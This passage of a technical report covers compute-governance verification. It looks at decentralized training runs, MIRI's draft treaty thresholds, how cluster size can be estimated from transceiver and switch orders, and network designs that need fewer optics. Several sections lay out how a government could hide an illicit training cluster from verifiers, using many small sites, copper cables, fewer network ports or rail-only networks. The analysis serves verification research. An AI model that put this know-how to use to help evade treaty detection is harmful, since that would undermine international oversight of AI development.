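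Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lower on some tests of common sense. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, by an unknown amount, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data. Training Covenant-72B took about one-eightieth as much computation as training Llama 3.1 405B.

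Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model trained in a different way. The company Macrocosmos divided the layers of a 100-billion-parameter model among 16 GPUs, which passed compressed intermediate results to one another. Three such chains, with 48 older A100 GPUs in total across five American data centers, ran at about 65 percent of the speed Cruz would expect from GPUs in one place. Macrocosmos stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B used. The run therefore shows that the equipment works, but not that the method produces a good model.

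### Estimates for larger runs

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet. The decentralized projects it studied in late 2025 had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional runs. Their computation was growing about 20-fold per year, compared with fivefold for conventional training, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts they will, because it does not expect them to assemble enough chips this decade.

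That reassurance applies to volunteers and small companies, but not to a government that already has thousands of undeclared chips. Such a government would have solved the problem Epoch AI considers hardest, and Epoch AI considers the remaining part feasible.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated such a case. Rahman assumed that the developer would keep each site below the equivalent of 16 H100s, the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, that the sites would have 100-megabit internet connections, and that the run could last two years.

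The simulator multiplies the computation by several efficiency factors. Waiting between exchanges reduces its value by 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the updates reduces it by about 1 percent. The largest loss comes from averaging many copies that have drifted apart by learning from different data. This leaves 15 to 90 percent of the value. A further factor applies if several sites share one copy. Rahman then makes a separate deduction because small sites can hold only small models, which gain less and less from extra training.

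| Computation after losses from distribution | Sites | Cost of hardware | Computation after also deducting for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how much computation a well-designed run in one place would need to produce a model of the same quality. By that measure, the $3.8 billion operation would be equivalent to about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 operations over 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. Increasing the connection speed to 1 gigabit per second lowers the hardware cost from $31 million to $13 million, while reducing it to 10 megabits raises the cost to $2.8 billion.

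The lower rows are much less certain than the top one. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The results are more pessimistic than Epoch AI's trend. At 625 sites, Rahman estimates a 6.6-fold loss, while the trend would imply a loss of about 3.5-fold. But Rahman also makes the optimistic assumptions that the developer has unlimited fresh data and can keep the operation secret for two years. Rahman also counts Covenant-72B's 94.5 percent as support for the simulator, although the connection speeds behind that figure are in doubt.

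### MIRI's memory threshold

MIRI added the memory test to its draft treaty in response to this work. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) explains that the earlier definition used only computing power to set the threshold at which owners must register a cluster. Small sites networked together already counted as one cluster, but inspectors who found one site would have had trouble proving that it was connected to the others, and the owner could have denied it.

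The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their computing power. Fifty A100s are just below the computing threshold but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 240 billion parameters at each site. Under the memory limit, the largest model that fits has about 91 billion parameters. A developer who wants a better model has to train a small one for much longer or split a large one across sites, and both are inefficient.

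MIRI expects the change to force a violator to use five times as many sites and to nearly double the cost. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives the same number of sites but estimates the added cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 operations. Neither cost increase would stop a government, and MIRI relies more on the extra sites to increase the chance of detection. Each site needs equipment and visits from technicians, any of whom might report the operation, and inspecting one site might expose the others.

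Rahman considers internet traffic monitoring and speed caps too easy to evade, and recommends registering chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. A distributed run needs more chips than an ordinary one because it wastes computation, so chip records become more useful as network records become less useful.

### False alarms and missed clusters

Inference clusters with fast networks produce false alarms. A company that copied DeepSeek's inference service at its average size, 227 servers with eight 400-gigabit network cards each, would order about 1,800 ports and might never train a model. A verifier could correctly infer that the buyer was building an AI cluster, but would be wrong to infer training. A full fat-tree network across thousands of GPUs is somewhat stronger evidence of training, since inference needs full bandwidth only within groups of perhaps 150 GPUs,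 but an operator who wants to send caches anywhere in the cluster might buy one too. These false alarms matter mainly under an agreement that restricts training but not inference.

Low-communication training causes a verifier to miss some clusters, and the number missed depends on the cap. It makes little difference for a cap of 10^24 operations, because a violator could exceed that cap in two years with 32 H100s. Those fit in four servers, and nobody would notice their network however the violator trained the model. Near 10^26, the violator would need billions of dollars' worth of chips and thousands of sites, which other methods have a good chance of finding. Low-communication training weakens detection most around 10^25, where a few dozen small sites could replace a cluster whose switches and transceivers might have attracted attention.

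Training across several sites can increase network purchases. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs that large companies spread over several data centers from those that communities organize over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives an example of the first kind, a run across 23 sites that exchanges gradients at every step. The links between sites alone would need about 240 large switches at each site and 4,800 kilometers of fiber. This equipment would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers, so a company would have little reason to skimp on it, and a verifier would have more orders to find.

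## Estimating cluster size from transceiver and switch counts

Most builders of training clusters arrange their switches in a fat-tree, according to *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025). A given fat-tree design needs a fixed number of switches and transceivers per accelerator, but that number varies between designs, so the same equipment order can fit clusters of very different sizes.

### The arithmetic of a fat-tree

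Suppose every switch has k ports and each accelerator has one network port. In a two-layer fat-tree, a leaf switch connects half its ports to accelerators and half to spine switches, so all its accelerators can send data to the spines at full speed at the same time. Each spine switch has one link to every leaf, so there can be at most k leaves. With k/2 accelerators on each leaf, the network connects up to k²/2 accelerators. At that size, it needs k leaves and k/2 spines, for a total of 3k/2 switches, or 3/k per accelerator.

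For 64-port switches, the formula gives 2,048 accelerators and 96 switches, matching a worked example in *Routing for Large ML Models*. *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (Solnushkin, 2013) used the same formula for the 36-port switches of the time, which could connect 648 machines.

A bigger cluster needs a third layer of switches, called the core, to connect pods of leaf and spine switches. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) lists k pods, each with k/2 leaves and k/2 spines, plus k²/4 core switches. Each pod serves k²/4 accelerators, so the whole network serves k³/4, with 5/k switches per accelerator. With 64-port switches (k = 64), that is up to 65,536 accelerators.

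The number of transceivers follows from the number of links. At full bandwidth, there are as many links between neighboring layers as there are accelerators. Each accelerator therefore accounts for two links in a two-layer network (accelerator to leaf, leaf to spine) and three in a three-layer one. If each link has a transceiver at both ends, there are four or six transceivers per accelerator, with one at the network card and three or five at switches. *TopoOpt* (2022) prices networks on the same basis. Its example, a three-layer network of eight-port switches, has 80 switches with 640 ports in total. Such a network connects 128 machines, so each machine accounts for five switch ports.

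### NVIDIA's H100 clusters

In NVIDIA's design, each H100 has a 400G network port. The switches have 64 such ports in 32 slots, because each slot takes an 800G module that serves two ports. A network with three switch ports per GPU therefore needs 1.5 switch modules per GPU, and one with five needs 2.5. At the server end of the link, each network card either has its own 400G module or shares a twin-port module with another card.

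NVIDIA's *Major Components*, a 2023 parts list, covers 127 H100 servers with 1,016 GPUs in a two-layer network. It includes 48 switches and 1,536 switch-side modules, or about 1.5 modules per GPU, as the formula predicts. It also includes 508 card-side modules, each serving two GPUs. ATOP's *How Many Optical Transceivers Does an NVIDIA H100 Cluster Really Need?* (2024), a blog post by a transceiver seller, instead lists 1,024 single-port card-side modules for 128 servers.

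The formulas also match NVIDIA's larger designs. In the table in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, clusters of 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs have two layers of switches, with 3/64 of a switch per GPU. Clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more have three layers, with 5/64 of a switch per GPU, so 16,384 GPUs need 1,280 switches. Growing past 2,048 GPUs with these switches therefore requires two-thirds more switch-side modules per GPU.

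### Newer designs

NVIDIA publishes a parts list for each generation of servers. NVIDIA's *Major Components* for the B300 (2025) describes an Ethernet cluster of 2,048 GPUs, and the one for the Rubin NVL8 (2026) describes an InfiniBand cluster of 4,608. Cisco (2026) gives two versions of a cluster built from NVIDIA's GB300 racks. One has a single set of switches, and the other connects every GPU to two parallel sets, called planes. All of these networks have two layers.

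| Cluster | GPUs | Switch-side modules | Switch-side modules per GPU | Card-side modules per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,016 | 1,536 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B300 | 2,048 | 6,144 | 3.0 | 1 |
| GB300, one plane | 1,152 | 1,728 | 1.5 | 1 |
| GB300, two planes | 1,152 | 3,456 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Rubin NVL8 | 4,608 | 6,912 | 1.5 | 1 |

(The Rubin total corrects an apparent misprint. NVIDIA lists 2,034 modules for the leaf ends of 4,608 links, but at two links per module the correct number is 2,304.)

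The number of switch-side modules per GPU doubled with the B300 because each GPU's bandwidth rose to 800 gigabits per second (800G) while the switch modules stayed at 800G. It fell back with Rubin because the switch modules went to 1.6T. In Cisco's one-plane version, each network card leaves one of its two 400G ports unused, so the cluster needs half as many switch-side modules for the same number of GPUs.

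Counting ports removes most of this variation. In all five clusters, the switches use about three ports for every network card port in use, as the two-layer formula requires.

Switch counts are less reliable than transceiver counts. The GB200 design from NVIDIA (2025) has three layers of switches at 1,152 GPUs, although two layers of the same 64-port switches could connect 2,048. NVIDIA gives every rack its own leaf switches, each serving 18 GPUs, so a leaf uses only 36 of its 64 ports. A spine uses 48. At 9,216 GPUs the design has 1,040 switches, but the formula gives 720. A verifier who used the formula to estimate GPUs from the switch count would get about 13,300, or 44 percent too many. Counting the transceivers would give the right answer, because unused ports need no transceivers and each GPU still accounts for five switch ports in use.

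The number of ports per switch also greatly affects the estimate. NVIDIA's newer InfiniBand switches have 144 ports, enough to connect 10,368 GPUs in two layers. A B300 design from NVIDIA (2025) has exactly that many links. For 9,216 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 192 switches, less than a fifth as many as the GB200 design needs for the same number of GPUs.

### Why published ratios differ

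Jensen Huang said in 2025 that each GPU needs about six transceivers at $1,000 each, according to Fierce Network. That matches the six link ends per accelerator in a three-layer network if each module serves one end, as it would with 800G GPU ports and single-port 800G switch modules. A three-layer H100 cluster with twin-port modules throughout needs only three modules per GPU, because each module serves two link ends.

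Published ratios vary much more widely than this. A blog post by FiberMall, which sells transceivers, has figures from 1.5 to 11.5 per accelerator. Most of the spread comes from what the company counted:

- For the A100, the ratio is 6 in a three-layer network with 200G modules, or 4 if copper cables connect the servers to the leaves.
- For the H100, it is 2.5 in three layers and 1.5 in two, counting only the 800G modules at the switches.
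- For the GH200, an older NVIDIA system with an optical scale-up network, it is 9 for that network alone. Adding a three-layer back-end network brings it to 11.5.

A verifier who uses a ratio from a different network design can therefore badly misjudge a cluster's size. FiberMall applies the three-layer ratio of 2.5 modules per GPU to a cluster of four "scalable units", the building blocks of NVIDIA's H100 design. But NVIDIA's parts list for four units describes a two-layer network. Dividing the 1,536 modules on that list by 2.5 would give 614 GPUs, when the cluster has 1,016.

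Some current systems fall further outside the usual range. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs many more transceivers per accelerator because its scale-up network is optical. By contrast, NVIDIA now sells Ethernet switches with built-in optics, which need no plug-in modules at the switch.

### From an order back to a cluster

Suppose a verifier learns that someone has bought 150,000 switch-side 800G modules for a cluster of H100s. That would be enough for 100,000 GPUs if the network has two layers of switches, which takes 1.5 modules per GPU, or 60,000 if it has three layers, which takes 2.5.

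The number of switches cannot show which estimate is right. If the buyer fills every slot, each switch takes 32 modules regardless of its layer, so both clusters need about 4,700 switches. Fewer modules per switch would show that some slots are empty, as in the GB200 design, but not which kind of network the buyer built, since either kind can have empty slots.

The switch model is more informative. With 64-port switches, a two-layer network can connect at most 2,048 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs would have to form at least 49 separate clusters. A single three-layer network could connect all 60,000. The better estimate is therefore 60,000 if the verifier has reason to think the order is for one cluster, but 100,000 becomes plausible if the modules are going to dozens of sites. An agreement that limits the size of a single training run might treat those cases very differently, although the builder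 could later connect the separate clusters.

This inference is weaker with newer equipment, because a very large cluster can be built with only two network layers. A two-layer network for 100,000 accelerators needs switches with about 450 ports, and a builder can get close to that port count by splitting each accelerator's bandwidth across several planes. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) considers a data center that would need four layers and 87,500 switches in a conventional fat-tree, or about 800,000 GPUs by the fat-tree formula. Two layers would be enough with four planes and a separate network for each position in the rack.

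The verifier can tell the two cases apart by counting the modules at the network cards. In NVIDIA's H100 design, 100,000 GPUs need 50,000 twin-port card-side modules, and 60,000 GPUs need 30,000. The ratio of switch-side to card-side modules is 3 to 1 in a two-layer network and 5 to 1 in a three-layer network. If the card-side modules have one port each, the ratios are 1.5 to 1 and 2.5 to 1, so the verifier should convert modules to ports before comparing them.

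| What the verifier observes | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Ports on card-side modules | Number of accelerators, if the number of ports on each is known |
| Switch-side ports divided by card-side ports | Number of layers: 3 for two layers, 5 for three |
| Switch model | The most accelerators that two or three layers could connect |
| Modules per switch | Share of slots in use |

In a detailed order, switch modules are easy to tell apart from modules for network cards and servers. NVIDIA says its current switches use modules with cooling fins, its network cards and servers use flat-topped ones, and the two are not interchangeable. They also have different part numbers. A record that lists only "800G transceivers" would not distinguish them.

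Card-side modules are the best single measure of a cluster's size because their number does not depend on how the builder arranges the switches. The verifier still has to know how many ports each accelerator has. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an older DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 A100s with roughly one port on the training network for each eight-GPU server. Anyone who assumed one port per GPU would have estimated about an eighth of its true size. The cluster needed only 122 switches, while a three-layer network of the same 40-port switches with one port per GPU would have needed about 1,250. Recent NVIDIA designs give every GPU at least one port, but a state hiding a cluster might accept fewer, as DeepSeek did.

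### How large the errors can be

The table below shows how the estimate from 150,000 switch-side modules changes when one assumption at a time is wrong. The starting assumptions are that each accelerator has 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth, every link is optical and at full bandwidth, and the verifier has seen the whole order and nothing else.

| Actual situation | Accelerators in two layers | Accelerators in three layers |
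|---|---|---|
| All assumptions correct | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Each accelerator has 800 gigabits per second | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 percent of the modules are spares | 95,000 | 57,000 |
| The order includes storage and front-end links, in the same proportion as Cisco's | 64,000 | 45,000 |
| The top layer has half the full bandwidth | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| Copper cables connect accelerators to leaves | 150,000 | 75,000 |
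| The verifier saw half the order | 200,000 | 120,000 |

Spares affect the estimate least, unless the buyer keeps a great many. NVIDIA's parts lists don't include them, so a real order should be somewhat larger. A buyer may also have unused network capacity. NVIDIA builds its clusters from units of several hundred GPUs, and advises customers who buy fewer servers to install the leaf switches and leaf-to-spine links for a whole unit. This could make the estimate far too high for a cluster of 300 GPUs, but would hardly matter for one of 60,000.

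Storage and front-end links are a larger problem, and their share varies by design. In NVIDIA's H100 list, the storage network adds 369 switch-side modules, or 24 percent. They have a different part number, so an analyst with the invoice could exclude them. But the 16 storage switches are from the same product line as the 48 back-end switches, and including them would inflate a switch-based estimate by a third. In the B300 list, the storage and management networks use the same module as the back-end network and add 17 percent. Cisco's list for 1,152 GPUs adds 956 modules of the shared type, which raises the total 55 percent above what the back-end network needs with one plane, or 28 percent with two. DeepSeek's A100 cluster put storage and training on one network, and its nearly 200 storage servers took about a quarter of the ports.

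Oversubscription reduces the number of switch ports per accelerator. If the leaves of a two-layer network have b times as much bandwidth to accelerators as to spines, the network has 1 + 2/b switch ports per accelerator. Full bandwidth (b = 1) gives three ports, and 2-to-1 oversubscription (b = 2) gives two. The formula follows from how Solnushkin divides a leaf's ports. Solnushkin includes an example with b = 11, which works out to fewer than 1.2 ports per machine, but considers such a network unsuitable for supercomputing.

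A moderate reduction in bandwidth may slow a developer's jobs only slightly. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded the communication in training and inference jobs and calculated how long those jobs would take on faster or slower networks, at scales of up to 4,096 GPUs. For xAI's Grok-1 and for inference with Llama 8B, the time hardly changed over a wide range of bandwidths and delays. Llama 70B was limited mainly by bandwidth. These are lower bounds on running time, so the real slowdown could be worse. Bonato and colleagues attribute roughly 20 percent of the cost of training frontier models to the network, so even a company that isn't trying to conceal a cluster has a reason to buy less network capacity. Oversubscription also distorts the ratio used to count layers. A three-layer network with half the bandwidth at the top has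 four switch ports per card port, which falls between the values for full-bandwidth networks with two and three layers.

Copper cables weaken the method more than the table suggests, because they replace the transceivers at the network cards as well as those at the leaf switches, and so remove the most direct count of accelerators. They only work over short distances, so a builder would have to put the leaf switches in or beside the racks they serve. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 3 meters for passive copper cables in its 800G generation. In the 1.6T generation, passive cables reach less than 0.7 meters, and active ones, which contain chips to strengthen the signal, reach 2.5 to 3 meters. NVIDIA's parts lists use fiber for these links, but a builder who wanted to hide the size of a cluster could choose copper where the layout allows.

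A partly observed order can also make one design look like another. If a verifier misses 40 percent of the card-side modules for a two-layer cluster, the ratio of switch-side to card-side ports rises from 3 to 5, the same as in a three-layer cluster. The verifier would then estimate 60,000 accelerators instead of 100,000, and the two counts would agree. This could easily happen if one company supplied the servers with modules already installed and another supplied the switches.

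Taken one at a time, the errors in the table produce estimates from 30,000 to 200,000 accelerators, and combined errors could widen that range. A verifier who knew the accelerator model and had a complete invoice with part numbers for both kinds of module could probably estimate the size to within 10 or 20 percent. With just the total number of 800G modules, the verifier could conclude only that someone is building at the scale of tens of thousands of accelerators or more, assuming the modules are for AI.

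## Cluster designs that need fewer optics

Cost and power give companies that build AI clusters openly a reason to buy fewer transceivers. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a full-bandwidth network for 30,000 GPUs costs $200 million and draws about 4.6 megawatts at peak. Engineers have published several cheaper designs, some already in production, and a state hiding a cluster could copy them. These designs are the main evidence against the premise that a builder cannot cheaply do without switches and optics.

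The simplest way to compare cluster designs is to count optical ends, meaning the ends of fiber links that carry an accelerator's full bandwidth. (One module can serve two ends, so there may be fewer modules than ends.) A conventional fat-tree has four optical ends per accelerator with two layers of switches and six with three. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, noted that the 64-port InfiniBand switches of the time could connect at most 65,536 GPUs in three layers. A full network for 100,000 GPUs would therefore need a fourth layer, which would increase the number of transceivers by a third. With 128-port Ethernet switches, three layers would be enough.

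### Copper inside the rack

The copper cables in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack carry only the scale-up network, and each GPU keeps its own back-end port. Patel and Nishball argued in 2024 that the rack therefore needs as many transceivers per GPU as older servers did. *RailX* (2025) counts 216 links of 800 gigabits per second for each such rack in a three-layer network, or three per GPU, as in any other fat-tree.

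A slower back-end network reduces training speed less when the copper groups are large. Wang and colleagues modeled the training of a trillion-parameter model at different network speeds. Raising the back-end bandwidth from 100 to 400 gigabits per second improved training time by 36 percent when each group had eight GPUs, but by only 8 percent when each had 256. A builder with groups that large could give up three-quarters of the back-end bandwidth and lose little speed.

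Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that NVIDIA's next rack doubles the speed of its scale-up network with the same number of copper cables, by sending signals both ways along each wire at once. But the rack also doubles the back-end bandwidth, and they expect most buyers to fit two 800G transceivers per GPU.

Larger copper groups have proved hard to build. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes a planned rack called Kyber, which would connect 144 GPUs entirely over copper, and a 576-GPU system of eight smaller racks, which would need optics between the racks. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Kyber's central circuit board had caused manufacturing problems. NVIDIA had also reportedly canceled a substitute made of two joined racks. The company replied only that its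 roadmap was intact. If the report is right, NVIDIA's copper-only groups will remain limited to 72 GPUs through 2027.

A single rack of 72 accelerators, which needs no back-end switches or transceivers, can exceed the limits in some proposed agreements. The Vera Rubin rack has about 20,700 gigabytes of accelerator memory, 16 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and about as much computing power at 16-bit precision as 290 H100s, compared with the treaty's threshold of 16. If it ran at 40 percent of its peak speed, which Patel and Nishball give as typical of very large training runs on H100s, it would take about 100 days to perform 10^24 operations, the lowest of the published caps on training.

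### Rail-only networks

In the layout NVIDIA recommends for large clusters, the first GPU in every server connects to one set of leaf switches, the second GPU to another set, and so on. GPUs that share a set of leaf switches form a "rail". Spine switches connect the rails so that any GPU can reach any other.

Wang and colleagues proposed leaving the rails unconnected. A GPU with data for another rail would pass it over the server's fast internal links to the GPU on that rail, which would send it on. They calculated the traffic from training GPT-style models with up to a trillion parameters and found that more than 99 percent of GPU pairs exchanged no data. Over 75 percent of the data never left the server, and the rest stayed within a rail.

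For 32,768 GPUs and 64-port switches, the design reduces the number of switches from 2,560 to 1,536 and the number of transceivers per GPU from six to four. With 128-port switches, it needs only two transceivers per GPU. Across the cases studied, the network cost 38 to 77 percent less and used 37 to 75 percent less power.

The savings estimates for the rail-only design are based on a transceiver price of $199, far below the $1,000 Jensen Huang quoted, but at $1,000 the smallest saving would only fall from 38 to about 36 percent. The size of the fast groups matters much more. The switch counts imply groups of 256 GPUs, so 32,768 GPUs would form rails of only 128 GPUs each. NVIDIA's 256-GPU system, the GH200, used optics for its scale-up network. FiberMall counts about nine modules per GPU in that network, which is more than the rail-only design saves.

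With eight-GPU servers, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have 12,500 GPUs on each rail. That is too many for two layers of 128-port switches, so each rail would need three layers and the builder would save no optics. With 72-GPU racks, each rail would have about 1,400 GPUs, and two layers would be enough.

The rail-only design should not slow the training of models that don't use mixture-of-experts. For those that do, Wang and colleagues estimated that the expert traffic would take 8.2 percent longer on A100 servers and 11.2 percent longer on H100 servers. This traffic made up 27 percent of the total in their example, so training as a whole would slow by less. They calculated these results with a mathematical model, which they checked against published training runs but not against a rail-only cluster.

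DeepSeek has since built a very similar cluster. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a design in which each of a server's eight GPUs connects to a separate two-layer network, and data can cross between networks only inside a server. With 64-port switches, this design could connect 16,384 GPUs at a network cost of about $4,400 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 GPUs, citing "policy and regulatory constraints".

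On 2,048 GPUs, DeepSeek-V3 trained at 272.8 billion tokens per day with the rails unconnected and 272.5 billion with them connected, a difference within measurement error. Unconnected rails therefore need not slow the training of a large mixture-of-experts model. The test did not demonstrate a saving in optics, because a conventional network of that size also needs only two layers. The main drawback of unconnected rails was in inference, where forwarding data through a server adds delay.

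### Multi-plane networks

OpenAI and Microsoft instead reduce the number of switch layers by splitting each GPU's port into slower links, one to each of several planes (parallel sets of switches). Every GPU connects to every plane, so the design does not need large copper groups.

Splitting a switch's links into slower ones gives it more ports, so a cluster can need fewer layers of switches. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second, which could connect 65,536 GPUs in three layers. The same switch can instead have 512 ports at 100 gigabits per second. Eight parallel planes of these switches connect 131,072 GPUs in two layers, using two-thirds as many optics and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network.

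The latest switches have twice the capacity, so four planes of 200 gigabits per second are enough. The saving is the same:

| | One plane, three layers | Four planes, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ports per switch | 128 at 800G | 512 at 200G |
| Largest possible network | 524,288 accelerators | 131,072 accelerators |
| Switches for 100,000 accelerators | about 3,900 | about 2,340 |
| Optical ends for 100,000 accelerators, at 800G | 600,000 | 400,000 |

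Four 200G links can share one 800G module. In one OpenAI cluster, a fault in one transceiver on a leaf switch interrupted links to four servers. Counting each of those links as a separate module would overstate the number of modules fourfold.

Split links would perform badly with older network software, which sends each transfer along one path and so uses only one plane at a time. OpenAI and its partners therefore developed Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using any path that fails. Araujo and colleagues measured 96 percent of the rated speed between two GPUs. When the faulty transceiver interrupted its four links during a 50,000-GPU training run, throughput fell by about 25 percent for a minute and then recovered. Before MRC, losing the link between a GPU and its leaf switch would have stopped the whole run.

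According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), all of the company's largest GB200 clusters use MRC, including those in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater data centers. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) presents it as an open specification, so other builders can adopt it if they have recent network cards. DeepSeek's engineers wanted to combine several ports in this way, but the cards in their H800 servers did not support it. A builder with smuggled servers of that generation might have to replace the cards or settle for unconnected rails.

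Adding planes does not always reduce the number of layers. Chu and colleagues expect NVIDIA's large InfiniBand clusters of Vera Rubin racks to have two planes with three layers each, which leaves six optical ends per GPU at full bandwidth. They also note that splitting links outside the switch takes extra fiber panels and awkward branching cables. For the 800,000-GPU data center in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, planes alone would remove a third of the links between switches. Adding a separate network for each position in the rack would cut the cost of links by 66 percent.

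### Islands with slower links between them

A builder can also keep full bandwidth within groups of several thousand accelerators, called islands, and provide much less between them. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that everyone who built very large GPU clusters did this in some form, because a full fat-tree cost too much. Meta joined eight islands into a cluster of up to 32,000 GPUs, with one-seventh of the full bandwidth between islands.

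One design for 100,000 H100s has four islands of 24,576 GPUs, each with three full layers of InfiniBand switches, and joins them through a fourth layer with one-seventh of the bandwidth. This takes about 6.3 optical ends per GPU instead of eight. With 128-port Ethernet switches, each island could connect up to 8,192 GPUs with two layers, which would reduce the number to about 4.3 per GPU.

Training can tolerate this because exchanging gradients between islands takes little bandwidth. The GPUs in an island first add up their gradients, leaving each GPU with only a small share of the total to exchange with the other islands. In the earlier example of DeepSeek-R1, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, or about 160 megabytes for each GPU in an island of 8,192. At one-seventh of 400 gigabits per second, the GPUs could complete the exchange in less than a tenth of a second of a 10-second training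 step. Even at one-hundredth of the full bandwidth, it would take less than a second.

The estimate assumes that the developer keeps all other traffic inside the islands, and this restriction makes it harder to divide the cluster among jobs. A developer who accepts it could remove most of the top layer without slowing a large training run much.

Some builders install no back-end links between islands. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm trains across several InfiniBand islands over its front-end Ethernet network, which is cheaper and already connects the buildings. Gradients then compete with training data for bandwidth, and slow data loading can delay the whole run. This arrangement would hide the connection between islands from a verifier, since every data center has a front-end network, but it would not change the orders for the islands themselves.

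### Copper cables to the switches

Passive or active copper cables can replace the optics on the shortest back-end links. A rail layout makes this difficult because each GPU in a server connects to a different leaf switch, often several racks away. Some builders therefore drop the rail layout and put one leaf switch in the middle of each group of servers.

In Patel and Nishball's 100,000-GPU design, a layout that connects GPUs to leaf switches with copper cables replaces 98,304 transceivers and makes a quarter to a third of the back-end links copper. Copper costs less, fails less often, and saves power. An InfiniBand switch that draws up to 1,500 watts with optical modules draws 747 with copper cables. However, data in this layout must pass through more switches to reach distant GPUs, which slows the all-to-all exchanges that mixture-of-experts models rely on.

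In February 2026, Chu and colleagues predicted that Meta would use active cables between network cards and leaf switches in its Vera Rubin clusters, once suppliers could deliver enough of them. They expected xAI to also use them between switches, at all three layers. Because active cables reach only about 3 meters at these speeds, a cluster that fills a large hall would still need optics for its longer links.

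Copper cables are hard to use in a multi-plane network. In the eight-plane design, each leaf switch serves 256 GPUs, which fill nearly four racks, so many of the GPUs would be too far from the switch for a copper cable.

### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch converts light into electrical signals, reads each packet's destination, and converts the packet back into light. An optical circuit switch only redirects the light from one fiber to another, so it needs no transceivers of its own. However, it can connect each fiber to only one other at a time.

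Google builds its TPU clusters around these switches. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company arranges 64 chips in a cube, four along each edge, and links each chip directly to its neighbors. Circuit switches connect the cubes into groups of up to 4,096 chips for TPU v4 and 8,960 for TPU v5p. Only the links that leave a cube need optics. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 of these links, so a cube has 96 optical ends for its 64 chips, or 1.5 per chip.

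The chips relay one another's data, so messages between distant chips take many steps. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a maximum of 16 steps for 1,024 chips in this arrangement. For the TPU 8i, a chip designed mainly for inference, Google chose a layout that needs at most seven. The published link counts for that layout work out to 1.25 optical ends per chip. The number of optics in a TPU group would therefore be weak evidence of whether the owner trains models or serves them.

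These figures cover only the scale-up network. Google now connects the groups with Virgo, a two-layer, multi-plane network of ordinary switches that can join more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips. If all Virgo's links are optical, they add about four ends per chip, though not necessarily at the same speed.

Builders of GPU clusters can use circuit switches for the top layer alone, which saves one optical end in six and all the ordinary switches in that layer. *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's A3 and A4 clusters as examples, and reports that Huawei and NVIDIA have deployed such switches or are evaluating them. But because each connection through a circuit switch is fixed, some links can become overloaded while others have spare capacity. In the paper's simulations, choosing the connections more carefully raised training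 throughput by up to 19 percent.

Shou and colleagues go further and propose putting the circuit switch inside the transceiver, so that servers form large rings with no separate switches. They estimate that this would cost 31 percent as much as the scale-up network of an NVL72. A verifier who looked only for switches would miss such a network, but it would need many unusual transceivers, which a verifier could look for instead.

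### 100,000 accelerators under each design

The table assumes that each accelerator has one back-end port and that every link is optical unless the design replaces it with copper. It excludes spares, the storage network, and the front-end network.

| Design | Optical ends per accelerator | Optical ends for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Four full layers | 8 | 800,000 |
| Four islands with three full layers each, one-seventh bandwidth between them | 6.3 | 630,000 |
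| Three full layers | 6 | 600,000 |
| TPU cubes with a full two-layer network between groups | 5.5 | 550,000 |
| Three layers, with optical circuit switches at the top | 5 | 500,000 |
| Two-layer islands, one-seventh bandwidth between them | 4.3 | 430,000 |
| Three full layers, with copper to the leaf switches | 4 | 400,000 |
| Rail-only with 72-GPU racks | 4 | 400,000 |
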